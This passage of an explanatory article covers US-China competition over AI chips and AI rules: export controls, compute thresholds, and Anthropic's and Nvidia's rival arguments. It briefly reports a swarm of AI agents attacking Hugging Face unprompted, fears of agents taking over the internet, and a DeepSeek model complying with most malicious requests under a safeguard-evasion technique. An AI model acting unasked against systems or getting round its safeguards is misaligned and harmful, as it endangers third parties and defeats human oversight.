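# How control of AI chips and control of AI rules depend on each other in US-China competition

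## Chips, rules and the computing power that links them

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell them to China and has usually refused to grant one. Over the same period, governments including those of the United States and China have been writing rules on which AI models companies may release, who may use them and under what conditions. Many analysts now think the competition between the two countries depends on both chips and rules, because control of one helps a government control the other. A government that controls the supply of chips can attach conditions to the AI that runs on them, and one that writes AI rules can decide whose chips its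 companies buy.

### How an AI chip is made

No country makes an AI chip alone. Phenomenal World's *Strategic Interdependence* (2024) attributes this to cost-cutting by American firms, which split design from manufacturing and later split off assembly and packaging, while firms elsewhere specialised in the steps the Americans had given up.

Chipmaking starts with design, in which engineers use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, lead the market for this software together with the German-owned Siemens EDA. Nvidia is far ahead among the designers of AI chips. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market before the export controls at 90%.

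A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, then prints the layout onto silicon wafers. The dominant foundry company is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Bradford and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that TSMC made 92% of the most advanced chips designed by US companies and 70% of the chips used in China. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced of these machines and is the only firm that sells the extreme-ultraviolet type. Some of their subsystems come from California and Connecticut.

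A processor is of little use for large AI models without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of this memory. The processor and memory are then packaged together on a single base, and TSMC also leads in packaging. A shortage of memory or packaging can limit production as much as a shortage of foundry capacity. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified memory as the bottleneck for the Ascend, the AI chip made by the Chinese firm Huawei. American buyers face the same constraint. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) reports that Nvidia's older Hopper chips and newer Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity, so in a tight market, making Hoppers for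 China leaves fewer Blackwells for everyone else.

Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn and Quanta, mount the chips in servers, and data centre operators wire the servers together. The largest operators are American. In June 2025 the Colossus data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI held 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s. Such data centres supply compute, the computing power available for AI, which can be measured in chips or in arithmetic operations.

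China's strength is in raw materials, at the other end of the supply chain. In 2022 it supplied 53% of US imports of gallium and 54% of US imports of germanium, which are both used by chipmakers, and its position in rare earths is even stronger. But it is a small producer of AI chips. The Institute for Progress estimated in December 2025 that Chinese output of these chips in 2026 would be 1% to 2% of American output.

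Analysts call a production stage with very few suppliers a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can cut others off. AI chip production has at least four: design software, lithography, leading-edge fabrication and high-bandwidth memory. A US firm is among the leaders in only two of them.

### What counts as an AI rule, and where compute comes in

AI rules take several legal forms. Some are statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Others work as a licence to release a service. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could sway public opinion. Technical standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how organisations should manage their AI systems, are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. International agreements, such as the Council of Europe's convention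 on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, bind only the states that join.

All of these need something a regulator can control. AI is usually said to have three inputs, which are data, algorithms and compute. The first two are hard to control because anyone can copy them at almost no cost and send them abroad in seconds. Compute depends on chips, which are physical objects. They have to be shipped, they are housed in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and inspectors can count them. Only a handful of companies make them, and a government can send orders to each one.

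Rule-makers already use compute to decide which AI models face extra rules. The AI Act, as adopted, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, and it imposes extra duties on that developer. A compute threshold is attractive because a company can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

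Compute also matters because it is needed to train the next generation of models, support more AI companies and cloud providers, and answer more queries with more computation spent on each, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. But the amount of compute needed for a given capability changes. Bradford and colleagues recount that OpenAI reportedly trained ChatGPT on 10,000 of the most advanced chips then available, while the Chinese start-up DeepSeek claimed similar results from about 2,000 weaker ones. DeepSeek still used Nvidia chips, so its case is weak evidence that compute has stopped mattering, but it does show that a rule tied to a fixed amount of compute will cover different capabilities from one year to the next.

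### How the export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. It keeps a list of controlled goods, and sellers need a licence to ship chips above certain performance limits to certain countries. In October 2023 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* set a presumption of denial for licence applications covering China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. For the other countries where it required a licence, the presumption was approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in one of the embargoed places. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore faced the same presumption of denial as a buyer in China. The Trump administration later dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration,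 which left it unclear whether the controls still covered such subsidiaries. BIS confirmed that they did in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes.

A second tool, the Entity List, names buyers instead of goods. Anyone who wants to send a listed party an item under Commerce jurisdiction must first apply for a licence. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy review the application. For most listed parties, they start from a presumption of denial, however harmless the item.

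Neither list would achieve much if a Chinese firm could order chips from a foundry in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule closes that route by extending US law to goods made abroad with American technology. It applies widely because practically every foundry uses some American equipment. A former BIS official quoted by Bradford and colleagues thought that one American tool among a hundred others is enough to bring a factory's output under the rule.

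BIS uses these powers together. In October 2023 it added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List. Foundries that make chips for these companies then needed a US licence before delivering the chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

BIS imposed the main chip controls as "interim final rules", which take effect before the public comments on them. It justified the haste by saying that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools and stockpile parts. Companies complained that the 2022 rule was too complex for anyone but a small group of specialists. BIS rejected the complaint but simplified the calculation that determines which chips need a licence.

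### Total processing performance

The result of that calculation is a chip's total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers processed

The formula includes bit length because a chip can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 4,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 9,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Multiplying the trillions of operations by the bit length gives 36,000 in all three cases, so a manufacturer cannot change whether a chip exceeds the threshold by quoting its speed in a different format.

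The October 2023 rule set the main threshold for data centre chips at 4,800. Three Nvidia chips have come up repeatedly in disputes since then. The speeds below come from CompareAll's *NVIDIA GeForce H20 (96GB)* for the H20, *Nvidia DC Chips Comparison* for the H200 and SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* for the B200.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP (speed × 16) | Relative to 4,800 |
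|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | about half |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 times |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 times |

*How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* lists the H200 at 15,840, a difference due to rounding. It lists Huawei's 910C, China's leading chip in late 2025, at 12,032, two and a half times Washington's threshold for restricting American chips.

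The 2022 controls still allowed sales of the H800, a modified H100. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese developers used it for training without significant problems. BIS then added the TPP limit and a limit on performance density, which measures a chip's TPP relative to its area, so that the rules also covered small but powerful chips. Nvidia designed the H20, a cut-down chip, to meet both limits.

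TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance. Running a trained model usually depends more on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory, and the H20 kept 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Developers can also make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to match the best American training clusters at about 50% extra cost. BIS seems to have recognized that memory matters. In January 2026 it began to review chips for China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if they stayed under two limits, which Compute Law Blog gives as a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second, is under both limits, but the B200 exceeds the TPP limit.

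TPP is also useful for comparing quantities of chips. In another analysis, the Institute for Progress estimated that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. That is 2.7 billion TPP forgone for 1.58 billion sold, or 1.7 times as much. The estimate depends entirely on the assumption that memory makers cannot expand output.

### Weaponized interdependence

The theory behind much of this discussion is older than the chip controls. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) observed that global networks tend to concentrate. Newcomers connect where others already have, large intermediaries enjoy economies of scale, and a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. This challenged a long-standing liberal view in international relations that global networks weaken attempts at coercion by making everyone depend on everyone else. Businesses build the hubs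 for efficiency, but a state with authority over them can use them for its own purposes in two ways.

Farrell and Newman call the first the "chokepoint effect", in which the state cuts an adversary off from the hub or penalises others for giving it access. The second is the "panopticon effect", in which the state leaves the traffic running and gathers information from it. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers can watch everyone else.

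To achieve either effect, a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it; market share alone is not enough. Farrell and Newman tested this on two cases. In financial messaging between banks, the United States and its allies could both watch and exclude other states, as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could watch even without its allies, but it had no domestic institutions for excluding other states.

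Chips were not one of their cases, and they mention global supply chains only as an area where similar processes seemed to be at work, but both effects fit chip controls fairly well. Refusing a licence is the plainest form of the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect is less obvious but appears in the licences that BIS now grants. Under the January 2026 policy, the Chinese customer must screen its own customers, and if it rents out computing power, the exporter must identify certain intended remote users, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). BIS therefore learns something about who is using compute inside Chinese data centres, which it would not learn by refusing the sale.

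The theory fits the chip supply chain less well on geography, because the two most important hubs, TSMC and ASML, are not American. Washington reaches them through the foreign direct product rule and the consent of allied governments, which those governments could withdraw. Farrell and Newman also limit their claim that hubs last to the short and medium term. Over a longer period networks can change, and a country that has been cut off has a strong reason to build its own.

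### What each government is able to do

Bradford and colleagues, writing as lawyers, develop the point about domestic institutions. They accept the usual view that the chip contest is a struggle between rival powers, but find that this does little to explain which measures each side chooses. They look to constitutions, agencies and the relationship between government and business to explain those choices.

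American presidents favour export controls largely because they can impose them without a new vote in Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and older emergency powers give them wide discretion. Subsidies need money from Congress, and the CHIPS Act of 2022, with its $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, nearly failed over unrelated spending disputes. But the controls have weaknesses. Chip companies lobby hard to keep their Chinese customers, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2023 that "there is no other China, there is only one China." The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is also short of resources for its new role.

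China's party leadership can direct ministries, state banks, city governments and companies towards one goal. It has done so by adding $47.5 billion to a national chip investment fund in 2024 and by asking Chinese technology companies to buy Huawei's chips. It can also close the Chinese market almost at will, leaving foreign companies little recourse. The system's weakness is that it has few checks on bad decisions. The state-backed chip group Tsinghua Unigroup went bankrupt in 2021, and the authorities removed a former head of the investment fund for corruption the following year.

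The European Union is home to ASML but has no unified export policy, because its member states keep control of national security. Washington therefore had to persuade only the Netherlands.

Bradford and colleagues concluded from this in 2025 that commercial and political pressures at home would restrain each side and that détente was likely to continue. Later events only partly support this forecast. The US decision to allow H200 sales to China is roughly what one would expect from their account of corporate influence, though it does not prove that lobbying caused the decision. The US restriction of November 2026 on remote access, which means renting chips in a data centre abroad, is evidence against the forecast.

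### Influence in both directions

Chip policy can produce AI rules. For a Chinese cloud company to obtain H200s under the January 2026 policy, the exporter's licence application must include assurances about the models that the cloud company's customers train, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Unless BIS authorises it, nobody may transfer the weights of those models (the numbers a model learns in training, which amount to the model itself) to an end user whom the application did not disclose. The US thus restricts the circulation of Chinese AI models through a condition on chip exports, without any American legislature having passed a law on the matter.

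Rules also affect the chip trade. In 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell limited quantities of its H20 chip in China. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the chip, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives, the Institute for Progress reports. The ban closed a trade that Washington had just reopened and pushed demand towards Huawei and its Chinese rivals.

### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

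- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- May 2023: China bars Micron's chips from its critical information infrastructure.
- August 2023: China begins to require export licences for gallium and germanium.
- October 2023: BIS adopts the 4,800 TPP threshold and extends the controls to more countries.
- May 2024: China launches the third phase of its chip fund, worth $47.5 billion.
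- December 2024: BIS tightens its controls again; China bans gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States and opens an antitrust investigation of Nvidia.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which covers chips worldwide and some model weights.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that rule.
- Second half of 2025: Chinese regulators ban imports of the H20.
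- December 2025: News reports say that the Commerce Department will allow sales of the H200 to China.
- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that its licence requirement covers Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate.
- During 2026: Presidents Trump and Xi hold a series of summits at which chips and AI rules are both at issue.
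- 19 November 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.
- December 2026: BIS is taking public comments on the new rule, with a deadline of 19 January 2027.

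## The case for restricting chips so that safety rules become affordable

The best-developed argument for treating chip controls and AI rules as one policy comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that the United States can risk slowing its own AI companies for safety only while it stays ahead of China, and that withholding chips is the best way to stay ahead. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, has made the case for chip controls to Congress.

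Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting chips. It competes with Chinese buyers for scarce chips. It also competes with Chinese open-source models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in remarks reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was beating OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. The timing was convenient for a company in the lead. But Anthropic has also given up some revenue by refusing, since September 2025, to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Its commercial interest is a good reason to check the argument's factual premises against evidence from outside the company, though having that interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

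### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Of the inputs to AI, chips are the one that a government can control most effectively.
2. A lead in chips becomes a lead in AI models.
3. A country with a serious rival can slow down for safety only by spending some of its lead.
4. Chip controls are therefore a condition of strict safety rules at home.

Chhabra argued for the first premise before a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) he called access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. This was partly because, of the three resources he considered critical at the frontier (energy, talent and compute), China lagged meaningfully only in compute. China has plenty of engineers, and in 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts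 of generating capacity, over ten times what the United States added.

He asked the senators to keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China and to resist sales of the H200 there. Relaxing the controls, he said, would come to look like "strategic folly" comparable to admitting China to the World Trade Organization. Many members of Congress from both parties already broadly agreed. A week earlier, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican whom Chhabra cites, had published an article demanding that Washington close a loophole in the chip controls. The administration decided to allow the H200 sales anyway.

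Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that sets out two scenarios for the competition, gives the fullest statement of the second premise. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and so find more ways to train models efficiently. Models now do part of this research, so a laboratory with more compute also has more automated researchers. In Anthropic's words, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Anthropic answers people who expect scarcity to make Chinese laboratories more inventive by arguing that a better training method multiplies the value of whatever chips a laboratory has, so the laboratory with more chips still comes out ahead.

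DeepSeek's cheaply trained models looked like a counterexample in January 2025. Amodei responded in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, and then in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He said that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold every year, and that DeepSeek was roughly on that trend. American companies had responded by spending more, because a better model was worth more. He conceded that the controls would never stop a company from collecting the 50,000 or so chips that DeepSeek probably had. But a million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and that many would be hard to smuggle.

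The third premise links chips to rules, and Amodei explained it most clearly in the same interview. If the two countries are level, each has strong economic and military reasons to keep pushing, and neither can stop to make its models safe without risking domination by the other. A law could end such a race among American companies, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. If the United States had a two-year lead, though, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on safety and still be ahead.

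A country can also build a lead by accelerating its own development. Amodei expected to need some acceleration, but it uses up the time that the lead was supposed to provide. He preferred export controls because they hold the rival back without using up that time, which creates "a larger buffer that we can use to govern the technology ourselves". He was fairly tentative about this and said the approach might prove futile.

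Anthropic adds that a close race would discourage governments from regulating, and that Chinese developers are less careful. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but they are less relevant to whether the United States would adopt safety rules if it were ahead.

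### From export controls to a plan for slowing down

In early 2025 the slowdown was hypothetical. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the evidence of danger was nowhere near strong enough to persuade two superpowers to pause, and guessed that agreements with China might make things 10% safer. His practical recommendations were about chips. For instance, he wanted Washington to ban the H20 because the newest models did more of their computation while answering questions, which the H20 was good at. In March 2025 Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasted Anthropic's support for stronger controls with the position of Microsoft and Nvidia.

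By June 2026 Amodei was also asking for binding domestic rules. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* modeled them on aviation safety. Outside experts would test every AI model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of any model that failed. Abroad, a coalition of democracies would coordinate these rules, share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members, and deny both to adversaries. Countries that met the coalition's standards could join, so access to chips would also give them a reason to adopt its rules.

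That summer, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that Anthropic endorsed the statement and Amodei signed it. On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry had to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

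The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
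3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to the summary of the passage on China in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). Amodei therefore urged Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking tools from China and to act against smuggling and remote access, Stan reports. He had become more worried about remote access, which in early 2025 he thought less urgent than chip sales because an American cloud provider can cut a customer off at once, while a chip in China can train model after model. By May 2026 Anthropic was citing a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

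Within hours Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the essay, according to an Axios account quoted in Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026). Beijing dismissed the essay, and Chinese researchers complained, accurately, that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at the same time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei restated the last step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

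Part 2 is mainly about American legislation. Amodei proposed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. But he rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the three chip measures that Amodei supported alongside these principles. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to adversaries, and the Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips are.

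### The same premise as an argument against rules

If safety rules reduce a country's lead, rivalry with China is also a reason not to have them. Opponents of American AI legislation had argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that this argument was "absolutely correct".

The Trump administration built policy on this argument. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, recommended removing regulations that hold back AI and advised federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, so the administration accepted the first two premises but drew the opposite conclusion about domestic rules. Earlier that month, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters had argued that differing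 state laws would hold American companies back against China. The campaign to override state laws continued after the vote.

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* shared the concern about a patchwork of state laws and preferred a single national standard, but it called the moratorium "too blunt an instrument" and opposed preventing states from acting if Congress did not. In Part 2, Amodei went further, writing that any federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield companies from liability.

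The disagreement returned in September 2026. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had been posting that week about winning the AI race.

Both camps value the lead, but Amodei wants to use part of it for safety, while the deregulators want to enlarge it. An estimate of how large a lead is enough would settle the matter, but neither camp has offered one beyond Amodei's illustration of two years. Without one, opponents of regulation can always say that the lead is still too small.

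Many safety rules delay AI development very little. In its comments on the Action Plan, Anthropic said the extra protections on its Claude Opus 4 model showed that safety protocols did not slow innovation. If so, the US does not need a lead over China to adopt such rules, and competition with China is not a reason to reject them, even if every chip control fails. Premise 3 properly applies only to rules that do delay development, such as a limit on the pace of automated research.

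### How much time a lead can buy

For rules that do cause delay, some simple arithmetic shows what the controls contribute. Suppose that both countries would normally improve their models at the same pace, and call that pace 1. Measure the lead in months of progress at that pace. Then

change in lead = (leader's pace − rival's pace) × months elapsed

If American companies work at half pace for a year while Chinese companies continue at full pace, the American lead shrinks by six months. If chip controls slow the Chinese companies to three-quarters of their normal pace, the lead shrinks by only three months, so American companies can keep up the slowdown for twice as long before losing it. These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism Amodei has in mind.

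He wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Four months earlier, Anthropic had put the American lead over Chinese laboratories at "at least several months" and hoped that tighter controls could extend it to 12 to 24 months by 2028. If China continues at full speed, a year's delay would use up a lead of several months. Either the controls have to slow China considerably or China has to agree to slow down, which is probably why the plan includes both.

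The formula treats the rival's pace as independent of the leader's, which may be wrong. Chhabra and Anthropic both say that Chinese laboratories keep up partly by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. A laboratory that depends on copying will slow down when there is less to copy. *America First*, a newsletter essay that starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model, raises the question of whether the United States could pace AI progress unilaterally. The more Chinese laboratories rely on distillation, the less of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down, and the less a slowdown would depend on prior chip controls. But copying can only bring a laboratory up to the frontier. To go further, it needs its own research, and a shortage of chips would then matter again.

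### Speed or safety

Companies can use the time a lead gives them to build more powerful models faster. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic itself is doing this, racing to stay in front so that others will follow its good practices, and that its racing induces them to race too. Amodei admits the tension, writing that being the leading company makes Anthropic's example more powerful, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

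The record since 2022 is not encouraging. The United States has had chip controls and the best models the whole time, yet by the summer of 2026 it had no federal law requiring AI companies to test their models, and Amodei himself said the companies were advancing "drastically faster." His best reply is that this period is a poor test. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. By 2026, he considered models a "gold mine" of such evidence, and the industry's leaders had begun asking to slow down.

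Even on a generous reading, chip controls make strict rules feasible but don't make anyone adopt them. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026) lists what pacing still lacked in September, despite the calls for it: an agreed definition, a way to check compliance, and a government that wanted it. President Trump had indicated that he was not interested, and some people thought he could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. If even one large developer refused to join, almost as much risk would remain as before. Karpf is also right to ask who should do the pacing, since a voluntary scheme leaves the decision with companies that profit from speed. The legislation in Part 2 is meant to address that problem.

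### China's response

Controls could also make the race worse. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead, which Amodei sees as a cushion, could convince Beijing that it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Because most advanced chips come from Taiwan, controls that provoked action against it would endanger the supply on which the American lead depends.

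Anthropic replies to a milder form of this worry, that controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. It points out that Beijing launched its main programmes for chip self-sufficiency years before the controls, and that those programmes have not produced a competitive industry. This is a reasonable answer about industrial policy, but it doesn't address the danger that a government might take drastic action because it expects to lose.

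There is a similar gap on diplomacy. Anthropic says talks on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, though he would use the threat of restrictions to get a mutual one. Singer thinks Beijing may change its mind about slowing down once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, evidence of danger would do more to persuade China to negotiate than the size of the American lead. Amodei himself said something close to this in early 2025.

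### What being ahead is worth

The case for restricting chips depends on how much the front-runner gains. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the belief that whoever first reaches something like human-level AI wins outright. Amodei has come close to saying this, comparing a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

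Bauschard asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. Drones need factories, minerals, energy and trained crews as well as good software, and China might have its AI at work in more factories even if an American company had the best model. Chhabra gave the senators evidence for this, testifying that China's manufacturing and defence industrial base was more than twice as large as America's and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large. He also said the United States could lead in frontier AI and still lose by adopting it slowly.

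Self-improving AI is the main reason to think that the frontier matters more than these other strengths. If models build better models, a small advantage could quickly grow into one that factories and shipyards cannot offset. But this also makes slowing down more dangerous. Amodei's speed limit would stop American companies from using the process that makes a lead decisive, and a rival without such a limit could overtake them. If self-improvement is weaker than he fears, slowing down is safer but also less necessary. Escaping this dilemma requires showing that a laboratory short of chips cannot run the process at full speed, because its automated researchers need compute for their experiments. The case for slowing down therefore depends on how well chip restrictions limit rivals' access to compute.

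The argument also depends on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei accepted in early 2025 that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. He thought this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to fall in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. The argument is much weaker if powerful AI is twenty years away, since China would probably be making competitive chips by then.

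## The case for selling American chips so that American rules spread

People who expect AI to improve gradually, with no endpoint in the next few years, have less reason to withhold chips. In a contest that lasts decades, the United States might do better if as many countries as possible ran their AI on American chips and also adopted American software, standards and contract terms. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, was the best-known advocate of this view. Its supporters in and around the Trump administration include Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs Jacob Helberg, and David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note on American technology controls, Huang's camp regards self-improving AI as ordinary progress, while Anthropic thinks it could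 give the front-runner a decisive lead.

Nvidia profits from the policy Huang recommended. It reported $12.4 billion of revenue from China in the six months to July 2026, about 7% of its total, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to the company. Culper Research, a short seller that gains if Nvidia's shares fall, estimated that China accounted for more than 20% of the previous year's revenue, including Chinese demand that Nvidia met through other countries.

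### How a chip sale could spread rules

The argument starts with software. Companies program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's platform. Their engineers tune code to it, and other developers build tools on top of that code. Moving to Huawei's Ascend chips would mean rewriting and retesting much of this software. Parekh notes that Chinese developers still build on CUDA four years after the first export controls.

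Contracts for American chips come with standards and security terms. Nvidia asked cloud companies outside China to keep Chinese customers below a ceiling, which has ranged from 30% to 49%, and to push out Chinese managers and investors. A data centre in Malaysia that wanted more Nvidia chips had good reason to comply, even though no legislature had passed the rule. Supporters expect such terms to last. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that switching costs rise with time and that the governance assumptions in the first system "tend to persist long after the initial contract is forgotten."

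Finally, selling chips gives the United States the power to withhold later supply. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so customers have to come back for more, and the seller can then set new conditions or refuse. This is Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect, and Washington can't use it against a country that doesn't buy American chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using this power to strike deals with countries that lean towards neither Washington nor Beijing.

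Refusing to sell would give Huawei the same advantages. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) reports that Huawei and Alibaba already market "AI in a box", a package of Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and trained models for buyers with little technical expertise. A government that bought the package would train its engineers on Huawei's software and sign Huawei's security terms. Huang's camp also thinks tighter controls speed up China's move to domestic chips. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huawei makes too few chips to take over many foreign markets soon, so this argument is mainly about the 2030s.

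### The American AI exports programme

President Trump made the argument official policy on 23 July 2025 with the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). The order declares that the United States must ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". To that end, it directs the Commerce Department to create a programme in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete "stack" of AI products: hardware and data centres, data pipelines, AI models, security measures, and applications.

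Much of what the order says about foreign rules is aimed at reducing them. It directs the State Department to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" regulatory conditions and to analyse regulations that could make American products less competitive. A country that followed this advice would probably have lighter AI regulation, but with strict terms on security and Chinese suppliers. Amodei's proposed coalition, by contrast, would hold its members to common safety standards.

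Commerce set out its terms in April 2026, in a notice in the Federal Register (2026):

- **Ownership:** The lead company must be American, and no member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.
- **Hardware:** At least 51% of its value should come from manufacturing in the United States, though Commerce can accept less. It may have to, since TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan.
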